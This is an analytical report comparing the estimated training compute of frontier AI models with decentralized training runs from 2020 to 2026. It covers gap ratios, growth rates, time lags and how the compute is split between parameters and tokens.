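The largest models of 2024 by training compute were Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates 3.8e25 FLOP for each, but the GPT-4o figure is based on test scores and is much less reliable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was next, at 3.6e25 FLOP.

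All three are below Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was therefore still the frontier run at the end of 2024. But if Google used a quarter less compute than Epoch AI estimates, Llama's run would be the largest. There is a good case for using Llama's figure in comparisons, because it is the only one of the four that Epoch AI could calculate from parameters and tokens. Using it lowers the 2024 numerator by a factor of 1.3.

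Either way, the largest run grew little or not at all during 2024. A few months into 2025 it was nine times as large.

### Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI identified it as the first model to pass 1e26 FLOP. Its estimate is 4.6e26, which it based on the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and Musk. The list marks this as "high-precision", which seems generous. xAI has also described Grok 3 as using about ten times the compute of Grok 2. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0e25, so the company's own comparison would suggest about 3e26, a third less than Epoch AI's figure.

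Epoch AI names Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at approximately 5e26 FLOP. In a separate analysis of the electricity, money and water that the run consumed, Epoch AI estimated that it took 246 million H100-hours. It started from what was known about Grok 3 and assumed how much xAI had scaled up. The two figures for Grok 4 don't fit together very comfortably:

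246 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP

This is what the chips could have done in 16-bit arithmetic at 100 percent utilization. Reaching 5e26 would have taken 57 percent, which is more than is usual for large runs. At 30 to 50 percent, the total would be between 2.6e26 and 4.4e26. xAI may have done part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, or one of the two estimates may be somewhat off. Epoch AI warns that both estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Transformer mentions a suggestion that xAI had completed a run of 1e27, but calls it dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 1e26.

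The estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Grok 3, disagree even more. Epoch AI's list has it at 6.4e25 FLOP, with a "low-precision" label. But when Epoch AI later calculated what OpenAI had spent on the run, it worked from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and, at the low end, 90 days of training and, at the high end, 165 days. With 40 percent utilization, those inputs give

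40,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

at the low end and 5.6e26 at the high end. Even the low end is almost twice the figure in the list.

The hardware-based range is more believable. Epoch AI says it has better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, than about its FLOP. The lower figure is likely due to GPT-4.5 performing poorly for its size, which makes a model look small when its compute is estimated from test scores. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

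The middle of the hardware-based range for GPT-4.5, about 2.6e26, is a little over half of Grok 3's estimated compute. At the top of the range, GPT-4.5 would have been the largest run of 2025. It is therefore uncertain which company held the record that year, but almost any combination of these estimates puts the record between 2.6e26 and 6e26. Epoch AI lists the next candidate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5e26 and marks the figure as speculative.

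### Why the largest known run barely grew after early 2025

By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about 9 percent more compute than Grok 3, but these figures are far too rough to establish so small a difference. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier versions of GPT had each used around 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI gives no number for GPT-5, so the best available figure is an upper bound somewhere in the range for GPT-4.5.

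Until recently, developers of most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new ways of training models to reason step by step made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it required far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance, though it stresses that this figure is rough, rests on limited data and varies with the test. In its illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

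That explains how OpenAI could manage with a smaller run, but applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 could have produced a better one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning at that scale needs many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and high-quality training tasks, which take a while to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

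OpenAI was also short of chips. In an estimate for Transformer, You said that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. Such a run would therefore have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than to develop GPT-4.5. Working from press reports and projections, it estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It also found that final training runs account for only a small fraction of such spending. Training compute as defined here excludes experiments, so a flat frontier figure in 2025 is compatible with fast growth in the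 rest of the compute used for development.

xAI also moved compute into post-training. As Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports, the company said it had spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If the pretraining was the same for both, Epoch AI's totals leave about 4e25 FLOP for the increase. Grok 3's reinforcement learning would then have been under 5e24 FLOP, or 1 percent of its total. That matches the old ratio between the two stages surprisingly well, but it could easily be a coincidence, since a modest error in either total would wipe out the difference or double it.

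Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, so it would soon no longer be a small part of total training compute. Tripling it would then take nearly as much additional compute as tripling the total. Epoch AI thought this would happen within about a year and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers only in September 2026, so that forecast is still untested.

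### What is known about 2026

Epoch AI says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that its data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Grok 4 is therefore the last point in the series with a firm estimate, though even that could be off by a factor of about two. Because the frontier run is defined as the largest to date, Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP is also a minimum for 2026.

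There are informal guesses. One outside analyst, writing in an online discussion, suggests about 1.3e27 FLOP for the pretraining of a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. The analyst didn't start from any leak about Mythos. The figure is an estimate of what a leading company could afford to use, on the assumption that it had about 200,000 H100s or a similar number of other chips, ran them for three months at 40 percent utilization, and trained in 8-bit arithmetic:

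200,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 7.9 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The last assumption doubles the estimate. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would perform about 6e26 operations, hardly more than Grok 4's training used. The counting rules in this series count an 8-bit operation the same as any other, so the higher figure would be valid if Anthropic trained in 8-bit, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

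You was more cautious in 2025, when he told Transformer that he didn't expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 until 2027.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025. It puts OpenAI's total at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90 percent interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic's at about 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines H100-equivalents by a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

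If OpenAI had put all of that into a single run for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, it would have performed about 1e28 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 16-bit. In practice, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, and in 2024 it had used most of the research share for experiments. If one run took a quarter of the research half, or an eighth of the total, it would come to about 1.3e27 operations in 8-bit arithmetic or 6.7e26 in 16-bit. The quarter is a guess, but the result shows that the informal estimate for Mythos 5 is about what one would expect from a company with that many chips.

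Individual sites were also large enough. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. On the same assumptions as before, the whole campus could have completed a run of 2.9e27 FLOP in 90 days. Lee calculates that a Microsoft data center in Atlanta could already do around 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the time GPT-4 took, or about 1.5e27 FLOP in total.

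A run of 1.3e27 was easily feasible, and one several times larger was physically possible. The minimum of 5e26 is also still possible, because a company with plenty of chips may prefer to use them for experiments, post-training and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025. The chip data are from the end of 2025, and OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the two previous years, so the largest possible run will have grown during 2026. The new data make a frontier run of 1e28 or more look very unlikely for most of the year, but they aren't enough to tell 5e26 from 3e27. Calculations for 2026 should use 5e26 as the minimum and 1.3e27 as an informal alternative.

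### How fast frontier compute has grown

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Its *Trends in AI* gives the same rate as a doubling every 5.2 months. Compounded over four years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 256, and sixfold growth multiplies it by almost 1,300.

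Epoch AI has also published slightly lower growth rates for other groups of models. Its report on compute thresholds projects that the training compute of the largest runs will grow 4.6-fold a year, and its *Data on AI Models* gives a rate of 4.4-fold a year since 2010 for all notable models.

The fivefold rate describes a trend among the top five models, so the largest single run can be well above or below it for a while. From PaLM in April 2022 to Grok 4 in July 2025, compute in this series rose by a factor of 200 in three and a quarter years. That is 5.1-fold a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's rate, but the growth came in jumps. GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as PaLM had eleven months earlier, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 2.4 times as much as GPT-4. The largest run then barely grew for 14 months, until Grok 3 raised it by a factor of nine.

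If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.7e27 FLOP by October 2026, nearly three times the informal estimate of 1.3e27 for Mythos 5. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, average growth since PaLM has slowed to about 3.3-fold a year. If Mythos 5 did use 1.3e27, the average is about 4-fold, at the bottom edge of Epoch AI's interval. The fivefold rate is therefore well supported up to the middle of 2025, but applying it to the largest run after that is mostly extrapolation.

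C (calculated) and E (estimated) mean the same here as in the table of decentralized runs. Within each year, the run with the highest central estimate comes first.

| Year | Run | FLOP | Basis | How far off it could be | Largest to date at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM (April) | 2.5e24 (C) | Published parameters and tokens | A few percent | PaLM, 2.5e24 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December) | 5.0e25 (E) | Test scores and hardware | About a factor of 3 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 |
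| 2023 | GPT-4 (March) | 2.1e25 (E) | Leaked chip count and duration | 1.8e25 to 3.4e25 if the leak is right | – |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (July) | 3.8e25 (C) | Published parameters and tokens | A few percent | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May) | 3.8e25 (E) | Test scores | Typically a factor of 2.2, sometimes 5 | – |
| 2025 | Grok 4 (July) | about 5e26 (E) | Scaled up from Grok 3, company statements | 2.6e26 to 4.4e26 at usual utilization | Grok 4, about 5e26 |
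| 2025 | Grok 3 (February) | 4.6e26 (E) | Hardware, training time, company statements | About 3e26 by xAI's own comparison | – |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (February) | 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 (E) | Cluster size and duration | 6.4e25 in Epoch AI's older list | – |
| 2025 | GPT-5 (August) | very likely less than GPT-4.5 (E) | Epoch AI's reasoning about post-training | No central estimate | – |
| 2026 | Mythos 5, informal estimate only | about 1.3e27 (E) | Assumed chips, duration and 8-bit arithmetic | About 6e26 in 16-bit arithmetic | Grok 4, about 5e26, as a minimum |

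## Did the gap shrink, hold steady or widen?

The gap shrank sharply between 2022 and 2024, and since then it has stayed about the same or widened somewhat. In 2022, Google's PaLM used about 20,000 times as much compute as GPT-JT. By the end of 2024, the frontier run used about 800 times as much as INTELLECT-1. The ratio rose to about 1,700 in 2025. The estimate for 2026 ranges from 1,000 to several thousand because outsiders don't know how large this year's frontier runs are.

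For 2025, for example, the gap ratio is

5 × 10^26 ÷ 2.9 × 10^23 ≈ 1,700

| Year | Frontier run | Decentralized run | Gap ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM, 2.5e24 | GPT-JT, fine-tuning only, 1.3e20 | about 20,000 | 8,000 to 20,000 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | No well-documented run | no usable pair | 40,000 to 400,000, by guesswork |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | INTELLECT-1, 6.0e22 | about 830 (630 against Llama 3.1 405B) | 630 to 2,500 |
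| 2025 | Grok 4, about 5e26 | Consilience 40B, 2.9e23 | about 1,700 | 430 to 2,100 |
| 2026 | Grok 4 as a minimum, about 5e26 | Covenant-72B, 4.8e23 | about 1,000 (2,700 against the informal 1.3e27) | 550 to 6,300 |

The ranges are wider than ordinary error bars because each end assumes several estimates are wrong in the same direction. The low end for 2025 combines the smallest plausible frontier run, 2.6e26, with the top of Epoch AI's range for decentralized runs, 6e23. The high end for 2026 assumes some company has completed a run of 3e27. The low end for 2024 is firm, because Meta published the numbers for Llama 3.1 405B and the frontier run can't have been smaller than that. The 2024 high end assumes Google used three times as much compute for Gemini as Epoch AI estimates.

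The 2022 ratio compares a pretraining run with GPT-JT's fine-tuning, but decentralized pretraining had probably reached about the same scale as that fine-tuning by then. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a 2021 run in which volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days what would have taken eight Nvidia V100 chips more than three months. In that time, eight V100s perform about 3e20 operations in 32-bit arithmetic at 30 percent utilization. They could do several times more in 16-bit arithmetic, but the volunteer models of those years were probably too small to use that much compute. A model of 170 million parameters, the size of DeDLOC's, would need about 300 billion tokens to use even 3e20 FLOP, which is as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3. If the volunteers did reach 3e20 FLOP, the 2022 ratio falls to about 8,000, which is still ten times the ratio for 2024.

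If GPT-JT is still counted as the largest decentralized run in 2023, the ratio of frontier to decentralized compute that year was 400,000. If an undocumented experiment was ten times larger, the ratio was 40,000. Either figure suggests that the gap widened sharply in 2023, when the frontier grew twentyfold and decentralized developers worked mostly on methods. But the evidence about the largest decentralized run is too thin to support a conclusion about a single year.

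The fall from 1,700 in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026 is an artifact of keeping Grok 4 as the frontier figure, for lack of a better one, while Covenant-72B used 1.65 times as much compute as Consilience. The gap has shrunk since 2025 only if the largest frontier run of 2026 used less than about 8.2e26 FLOP. The informal estimate for Mythos 5 is above that if Anthropic trained in 8-bit arithmetic and below it if Anthropic used 16-bit.

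### How large is a gap of 1,000?

Observers describe the current gap very differently. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, presents decentralized training as a third competitor that is catching up with the United States and China. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls Covenant-72B impressive but "a long way from the frontier" in *ImportAI 449*. He notes that the run used perhaps 160 chips, while frontier companies use tens or hundreds of thousands.

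*ÜberWeb* (2026) uses the 6ND formula to estimate that Alibaba's open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B took 8.6e23 and 1.7e24 FLOP to train. By that estimate, the record decentralized run used a little over half as much compute as Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a good laptop.

On the other hand, Covenant-72B is not unusually small for an open model. In an earlier count of 81 models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP, Epoch AI found that almost half had published weights, and that most of those had used between 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP. Covenant-72B is in the middle of that range. Decentralized developers have caught up with many open models from a few years ago, but this is weak evidence about their distance from the largest runs, which have also grown.

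### Epoch AI's case that the gap is closing

The best-known evidence that the gap is shrinking is Epoch AI's December 2025 review. It found that the compute of decentralized training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier compute was growing about fivefold a year. The largest decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs, but they would eventually catch up if both trends continued.

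The 600,000-fold figure is easiest to interpret by working backward. If it ends with Consilience, at 2.9e23 FLOP, it must start at

2.9 × 10^23 ÷ 600,000 ≈ 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP

A single H100 at 40 percent utilization would finish that in about 20 minutes. If the end point is elsewhere in Epoch AI's range of 6e22 to 6e23, the starting point is between 1e17 and 1e18, or 4 to 42 minutes on the same chip. The largest decentralized project of 2020 was therefore a small experiment. Researchers were then testing whether such training could work at all. Ryabinin and Gusev proposed Learning@home that year, a scheme for spreading the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over volunteers' computers.

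The frontier run in 2020 was OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took about 3.2e23 FLOP. The gap ratio that year was therefore roughly 650,000, with a range from 300,000 to 3 million. By this estimate, the gap shrank by a factor of almost 400 between 2020 and 2025, so Epoch AI is clearly right about the period as a whole.

The annual growth rate of decentralized training compute is less certain than the total increase. A 600,000-fold increase would take about 4.4 years at 20-fold a year, but over five full years it would average only 14-fold a year. The difference may arise because Epoch AI fitted a line through many projects, or measured between particular dates in 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI also says that compute among the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at fivefold a year. Dividing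 600,000 by 10,000 would suggest that the gap shrank only 60-fold, but the two totals apparently cover periods of different lengths.

The remaining 1,000-fold gap is a fair order-of-magnitude estimate, though it slightly understates the difference. Grok 4 used about 830 times as much compute as the top of Epoch AI's range for decentralized runs, 1,700 times as much as Consilience and 8,300 times as much as INTELLECT-1.

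Epoch AI also compares speeds, and there the gap looks smaller. It gives 9e17 FLOP/s as the "effective throughput" of Templar, the network that was training Covenant-72B at the time, and estimates that a frontier data center could train about 300 times faster. But the published details of the run imply a much lower speed. Each round processed about 200 million tokens in a little over 21 minutes:

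6 × 72 billion × 200 million ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s

That is 13 times less than Epoch AI's figure of 9e17, probably because Epoch AI's figure is the network's theoretical peak. Each participant needed eight B200 chips, and a B200 can perform about 4.5e15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. With an average of 24.4 active participants, the peak comes to 8.8e17, which nearly matches Epoch AI's figure. The data-center figure, by contrast, already accounts for 30 percent utilization. If both figures count only the work that goes into the model, the frontier site is about 4,400 times faster, rather than 300 times.

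### Most of the growth came before 2025

The records don't support a constant growth rate of 20-fold a year, which would mean that decentralized runs are still gaining quickly on the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, about 42 percent of the 600,000-fold growth came before GPT-JT in November 2022, another 46 percent between GPT-JT and INTELLECT-1, and only 12 percent between INTELLECT-1 and Consilience.

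The next table splits the period at GPT-JT and INTELLECT-1. The rates in the first row are rough because they rely on the starting point implied by Epoch AI's total.

| Period | Growth of the decentralized record | Per year | Growth of the frontier record | Per year | Effect on the gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to November 2022 | about 260-fold | roughly 10-fold | 8-fold | 2.3-fold | shrank about 30-fold |
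| November 2022 to November 2024 | about 480-fold | 22-fold | 20-fold | 4.4-fold | shrank about 24-fold |
| November 2024 to March 2026 | 7.9-fold | 4.7-fold | 10-fold | 5.6-fold | grew by about a quarter |

Decentralized training compute grew fast early on partly because the first projects were so small. Going from a toy model trained for an hour to a modest model trained for a few weeks on a few more machines can increase compute a hundredfold. No frontier company could scale up that easily in 2020, because training GPT-3 had already taken a large cluster.

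The jump to INTELLECT-1 came after start-ups moved into decentralized training. Kryś and colleagues describe the rapid rise of these companies from about the beginning of 2024, and estimate that the most prominent ones had raised around $145 million in venture capital by mid-2025, including $50 million for Nous Research and $20 million for Prime Intellect. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, 30 independent sponsors provided H100 servers for INTELLECT-1. Developers also had better methods by then, above all DiLoCo, introduced in November 2023. Together, these changes let developers go from fine-tuning a model on a few billion tokens to pretraining one on a trillion.

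Much of that jump can't be repeated because it came from replacing spare hardware with modern data-center chips, which the record run already uses. Further growth requires more chips, faster chips or longer runs, and frontier companies are pursuing all three with far more money.

The record for decentralized training compute rose 7.9-fold, from 6.0e22 FLOP for INTELLECT-1 to 4.75e23 FLOP for Covenant-72B. If Covenant-72B finished training in March 2026, when Covenant AI published it, the increase took 16 months, a rate of 4.7-fold a year. If training ended in February, the rate was 5.2-fold a year. Both rates are close to Epoch AI's fivefold a year for frontier runs, and well within its interval of fourfold to sixfold. Both runs are among the best documented of any, decentralized or frontier, so errors in the FLOP counts hardly affect the result.

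At 20-fold growth a year, the record would have reached about 3.3e24 FLOP by March 2026, seven times what Covenant-72B used. No larger run is known since then. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, still lists Covenant-72B as the largest known model pretrained on decentralized infrastructure. When the months without a new record are included, growth since INTELLECT-1 has slowed to about 2.9-fold a year. The record would have to be about 1.3e24 FLOP, or 2.8 times Covenant-72B, to be on a fivefold-a-year trend in October 2026.

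These rates depend on very few runs, so a single large project could change them. If Nous had completed its original plan for Consilience, the run would have used 80 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and finishing by May 2026 would have kept up the 20-fold rate. The rate since 2024 therefore reflects what developers have done so far and is weak evidence of what they could do with more money or patience.

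### The ratio depends on which frontier run one picks

The frontier record moves in jumps, and INTELLECT-1 finished just before the largest one. The natural comparison at the time was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released four months earlier and which Dong and colleagues discuss side by side with INTELLECT-1. The ratio between the two is about 630. Less than three months after INTELLECT-1 finished, xAI released Grok 3, and the ratio became

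4.6 × 10^26 ÷ 6 × 10^22 ≈ 7,700

or 5,000 with the lower estimate for Grok 3 of 3e26. Nothing about INTELLECT-1 had changed. A difference of a few months in the date of comparison moved the ratio by a factor of eight to twelve, which is more than any plausible change between 2024 and 2026.

The frontier series uses release dates, which lag behind training, and this gives those who believe the gap is closing a reasonable argument. xAI had probably done much of the computing for Grok 3 before INTELLECT-1 finished, so the true gap at the end of 2024 may have been closer to 7,700 times than to 830 times. If it was 7,700 times, then it shrank about sevenfold in 16 months, based on a comparison of Covenant-72B with Grok 4. It still shrank almost threefold if the informal figure of 1.3e27 FLOP is used as the 2026 frontier.

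But the argument depends on starting the comparison right after a jump. If the comparison instead starts with Llama 3.1 and ends with the 1.3e27 FLOP run, the gap grows more than fourfold, from 630 times to 2,700 times. Both comparisons use well-documented decentralized runs, but each picks the frontier model that supports its conclusion.

A smooth trend line avoids the problem. Suppose that frontier compute started at PaLM's 2.5e24 FLOP in April 2022 and then grew exactly fivefold a year. At the end of INTELLECT-1, 31 months later, it would have been

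2.5 × 10^24 × 5^(31/12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

and at the time of Covenant-72B, another 16 months later, about 1.4e27. Dividing by the two decentralized runs gives

| Run | Smooth frontier trend | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-JT, November 2022 | 6.5e24 | about 51,000 |
| INTELLECT-1, November 2024 | 1.6e26 | about 2,700 |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 1.4e27 | about 2,900 |

Measured against this line, the gap shrank 19-fold between GPT-JT and INTELLECT-1 and then barely changed. Starting the line from Grok 4 instead of PaLM gives gaps of 2,800x and 3,100x for the last two runs, so the choice of starting point hardly matters.

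The growth rate matters a little more. If frontier compute grew fourfold a year, it would have grown 6.3-fold in the 16 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, and the ratio would have fallen by 20 percent. At sixfold a year, it would have grown 10.9-fold, and the ratio would have risen by 38 percent. Epoch AI has elsewhere summarized frontier growth as four- to fivefold a year, which puts the change between a 20 percent fall and an 8 percent rise. The ratio had fallen by more than nine-tenths in the previous two years, so a change this small over 16 months is best described as steady.

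In late 2024 the trend line was about three times higher than the training compute of any model a company had released, and after the middle of 2025 it is an extrapolation. It is useful for showing the direction of change, but the ratios it gives, 2,700 and 2,900, are not a substitute for those based on actual runs.

### How many years behind are decentralized runs?

The time lag has a large advantage over the ratio because it doesn't depend on guesses about Grok 4 or Mythos 5. It compares a decentralized run with much older frontier models, whose developers published the models' sizes.

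Only language models count as markers here. Some game-playing systems used comparable amounts of compute much earlier, but their developers faced a different problem from building a language model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, generated its own training data by playing Go against itself. By hardware-based estimates, it passed 1e23 FLOP in 2017, so including it would put INTELLECT-1 seven years behind.

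GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, used 3.2e23 FLOP, about five times as much as INTELLECT-1 used in November 2024. INTELLECT-1 was therefore at least 4.5 years behind the frontier. The lag was 4.8 years if Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, also used more than INTELLECT-1's roughly 6e22 FLOP, which it probably did.

Covenant-72B used more compute than GPT-3, so it needs a later marker. DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

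6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP

Gopher's training compute was just above Covenant-72B's 4.75e23 FLOP, so the lag is about 4.3 years. Microsoft and Nvidia had announced a larger model, Megatron-Turing NLG, two months before Gopher. By the same formula, it took about 8.6e23 FLOP. Measured from that model, the lag is 4.4 years.

| Decentralized run | First frontier language model at that level | Time lag |
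|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (November 2024) | GPT-3 (May 2020), or probably Meena (January 2020) | 4.5 to 4.8 years |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Gopher (December 2021), or Megatron-Turing NLG (October 2021) | 4.3 to 4.4 years |

So the lag shortened by a few months at most, even though the ratio rose slightly. The two measures can disagree because the ratio depends on how fast frontier compute grew from 2024 to 2026, while the lag depends on how fast it grew in 2020 and 2021. Growth was slow for a while after GPT-3. Gopher came 19 months later and used only 1.6 times as much compute, so decentralized developers could go from GPT-3's level to Gopher's with a fairly small increase.

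The next frontier runs to match are much larger. PaLM reached 2.5e24 FLOP in April 2022, more than five times the compute of Covenant-72B. That was four and a half years before October 2026, so the lag will be longer than 4.5 years when a decentralized run reaches PaLM's level. GPT-4 followed eleven months after PaLM with about eight times the compute, an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP. Matching it with a lag of 4.5 years would require completing a decentralized run 44 times as large as Covenant-72B by September 2027.

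Comparing models by performance instead of compute makes the lag look shorter. Clark notes that Covenant-72B matches the performance of Llama 2, which Meta released less than three years earlier, in July 2023. But Llama 2 was not a frontier model when it was released. GPT-4 had come out four months before and had used about 25 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model. Covenant AI also benefited from datasets and training methods that didn't exist in 2023, so part of the apparent progress came from those and not from the size of its run.

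### Could errors in the estimates change the answer?

Any reasonable error would still leave the gap smaller in 2024 than in 2022. If Google used three times as much compute for Gemini as Epoch AI estimates, the 2024 ratio rises to 2,500. If volunteers had already reached 3e20 FLOP before GPT-JT, the 2022 ratio falls to 8,000. With both corrections, the gap shrank threefold instead of 24-fold. The size of the decrease is therefore unreliable, particularly since one of the two decentralized runs only fine-tuned a finished model.

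For the time since 2024, the direction is uncertain and the amount is small. The cleanest starting point is the ratio of 630 between Llama 3.1 and INTELLECT-1, because both developers published their numbers. From there, most of the uncertainty is in the present frontier:

- If the largest run so far used only 2.6e26 FLOP, the low end of the estimates for Grok 4, the ratio is now 550 and the gap has shrunk by about 14 percent.
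- If it used 5e26, the ratio is about 1,050 and the gap has grown by two-thirds.
- If it used 1.3e27, the ratio is about 2,700 and the gap has more than quadrupled.

The gap could have shrunk substantially since 2024 only if the 2024 frontier was much larger than Llama 3.1 and today's frontier is close to Grok 4. The first condition would hold if Epoch AI has badly underestimated Gemini's training compute, or if one counts models like Grok 3 that companies had not yet released. The second would mean that a year with much larger data centers produced no much larger model. Both conditions could hold, but the chip estimates for 2026 make that the less likely case. Transformer likewise considers the slowdown of 2025 temporary.

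A substantial increase would only require one company to have trained a model with two or three times as much compute as Grok 4 in the fifteen months since July 2025. Nobody outside the companies can yet confirm whether one has. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg tracks the largest run in Epoch AI's database through August 2026 and warns that estimates for recent and undisclosed models may still change. If Epoch AI revises its estimate of the 2026 frontier upward, the gap will widen, because Covenant-72B's compute is already known to within a few percent.

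## How much of the gap is in parameters and how much in tokens?

In 2024 the gap was somewhat larger in parameters than in tokens. Since then decentralized developers have made their models seven times bigger while training them on about the same number of tokens, and most of the gap is now in tokens.

Because C = 6ND, the gap ratio is the parameter ratio multiplied by the token ratio. For INTELLECT-1 and Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation is

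(405 billion ÷ 10 billion) × (15.6 trillion ÷ 1 trillion) = 40.5 × 15.6 ≈ 630

Meta's model had about 40 times as many parameters and was trained on about 16 times as many tokens. On a logarithmic scale, parameters account for 57 percent of the gap in training compute.

In the 2022 pair, by contrast, more of the gap is in tokens than in parameters. PaLM had 90 times as many parameters as GPT-JT and was trained on about 220 times as many tokens. But Together only meant to fine-tune GPT-JT briefly, so the token ratio is weak evidence of how much text a decentralized network could have processed.

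### Decentralized models grew, but their training data didn't

The record decentralized runs grew from 10 billion parameters to 40 billion and then 72 billion, and trained on 1 trillion, 1.2 trillion and 1.1 trillion tokens, respectively. Covenant-72B used 7.9 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, with 7.2 times the parameters and 1.1 times the tokens.

Whether this was a sensible way to grow depends on how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. A bigger model can learn more from each token, but it needs more compute per token, so it can be trained on less text with the same compute. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most additional compute should go into parameters. Developers followed that advice for a while, training GPT-3 on 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM on 1.4. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters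 and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much text.

Researchers still use the rule as a reference point. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, for example, treats 20 billion tokens as compute-optimal for a model with 1 billion parameters. Substituting D = 20N into the compute formula gives

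C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C ÷ 120)

This makes it possible to calculate what size of model each decentralized developer should have trained with the compute it used.

| Run | Parameters and tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute-optimal choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 100 | 22 billion, 0.45 trillion |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 30 | 49 billion, 0.98 trillion |
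| Covenant-72B | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | 15 | 63 billion, 1.26 trillion |

INTELLECT-1 was less than half its compute-optimal size, so the next developers had good reason to use their extra compute on a bigger model. Covenant-72B is slightly larger than its compute-optimal size, so it would no longer make sense to put extra compute into model size alone. A developer who followed the compute-optimal rule with 100 times Covenant-72B's compute would train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

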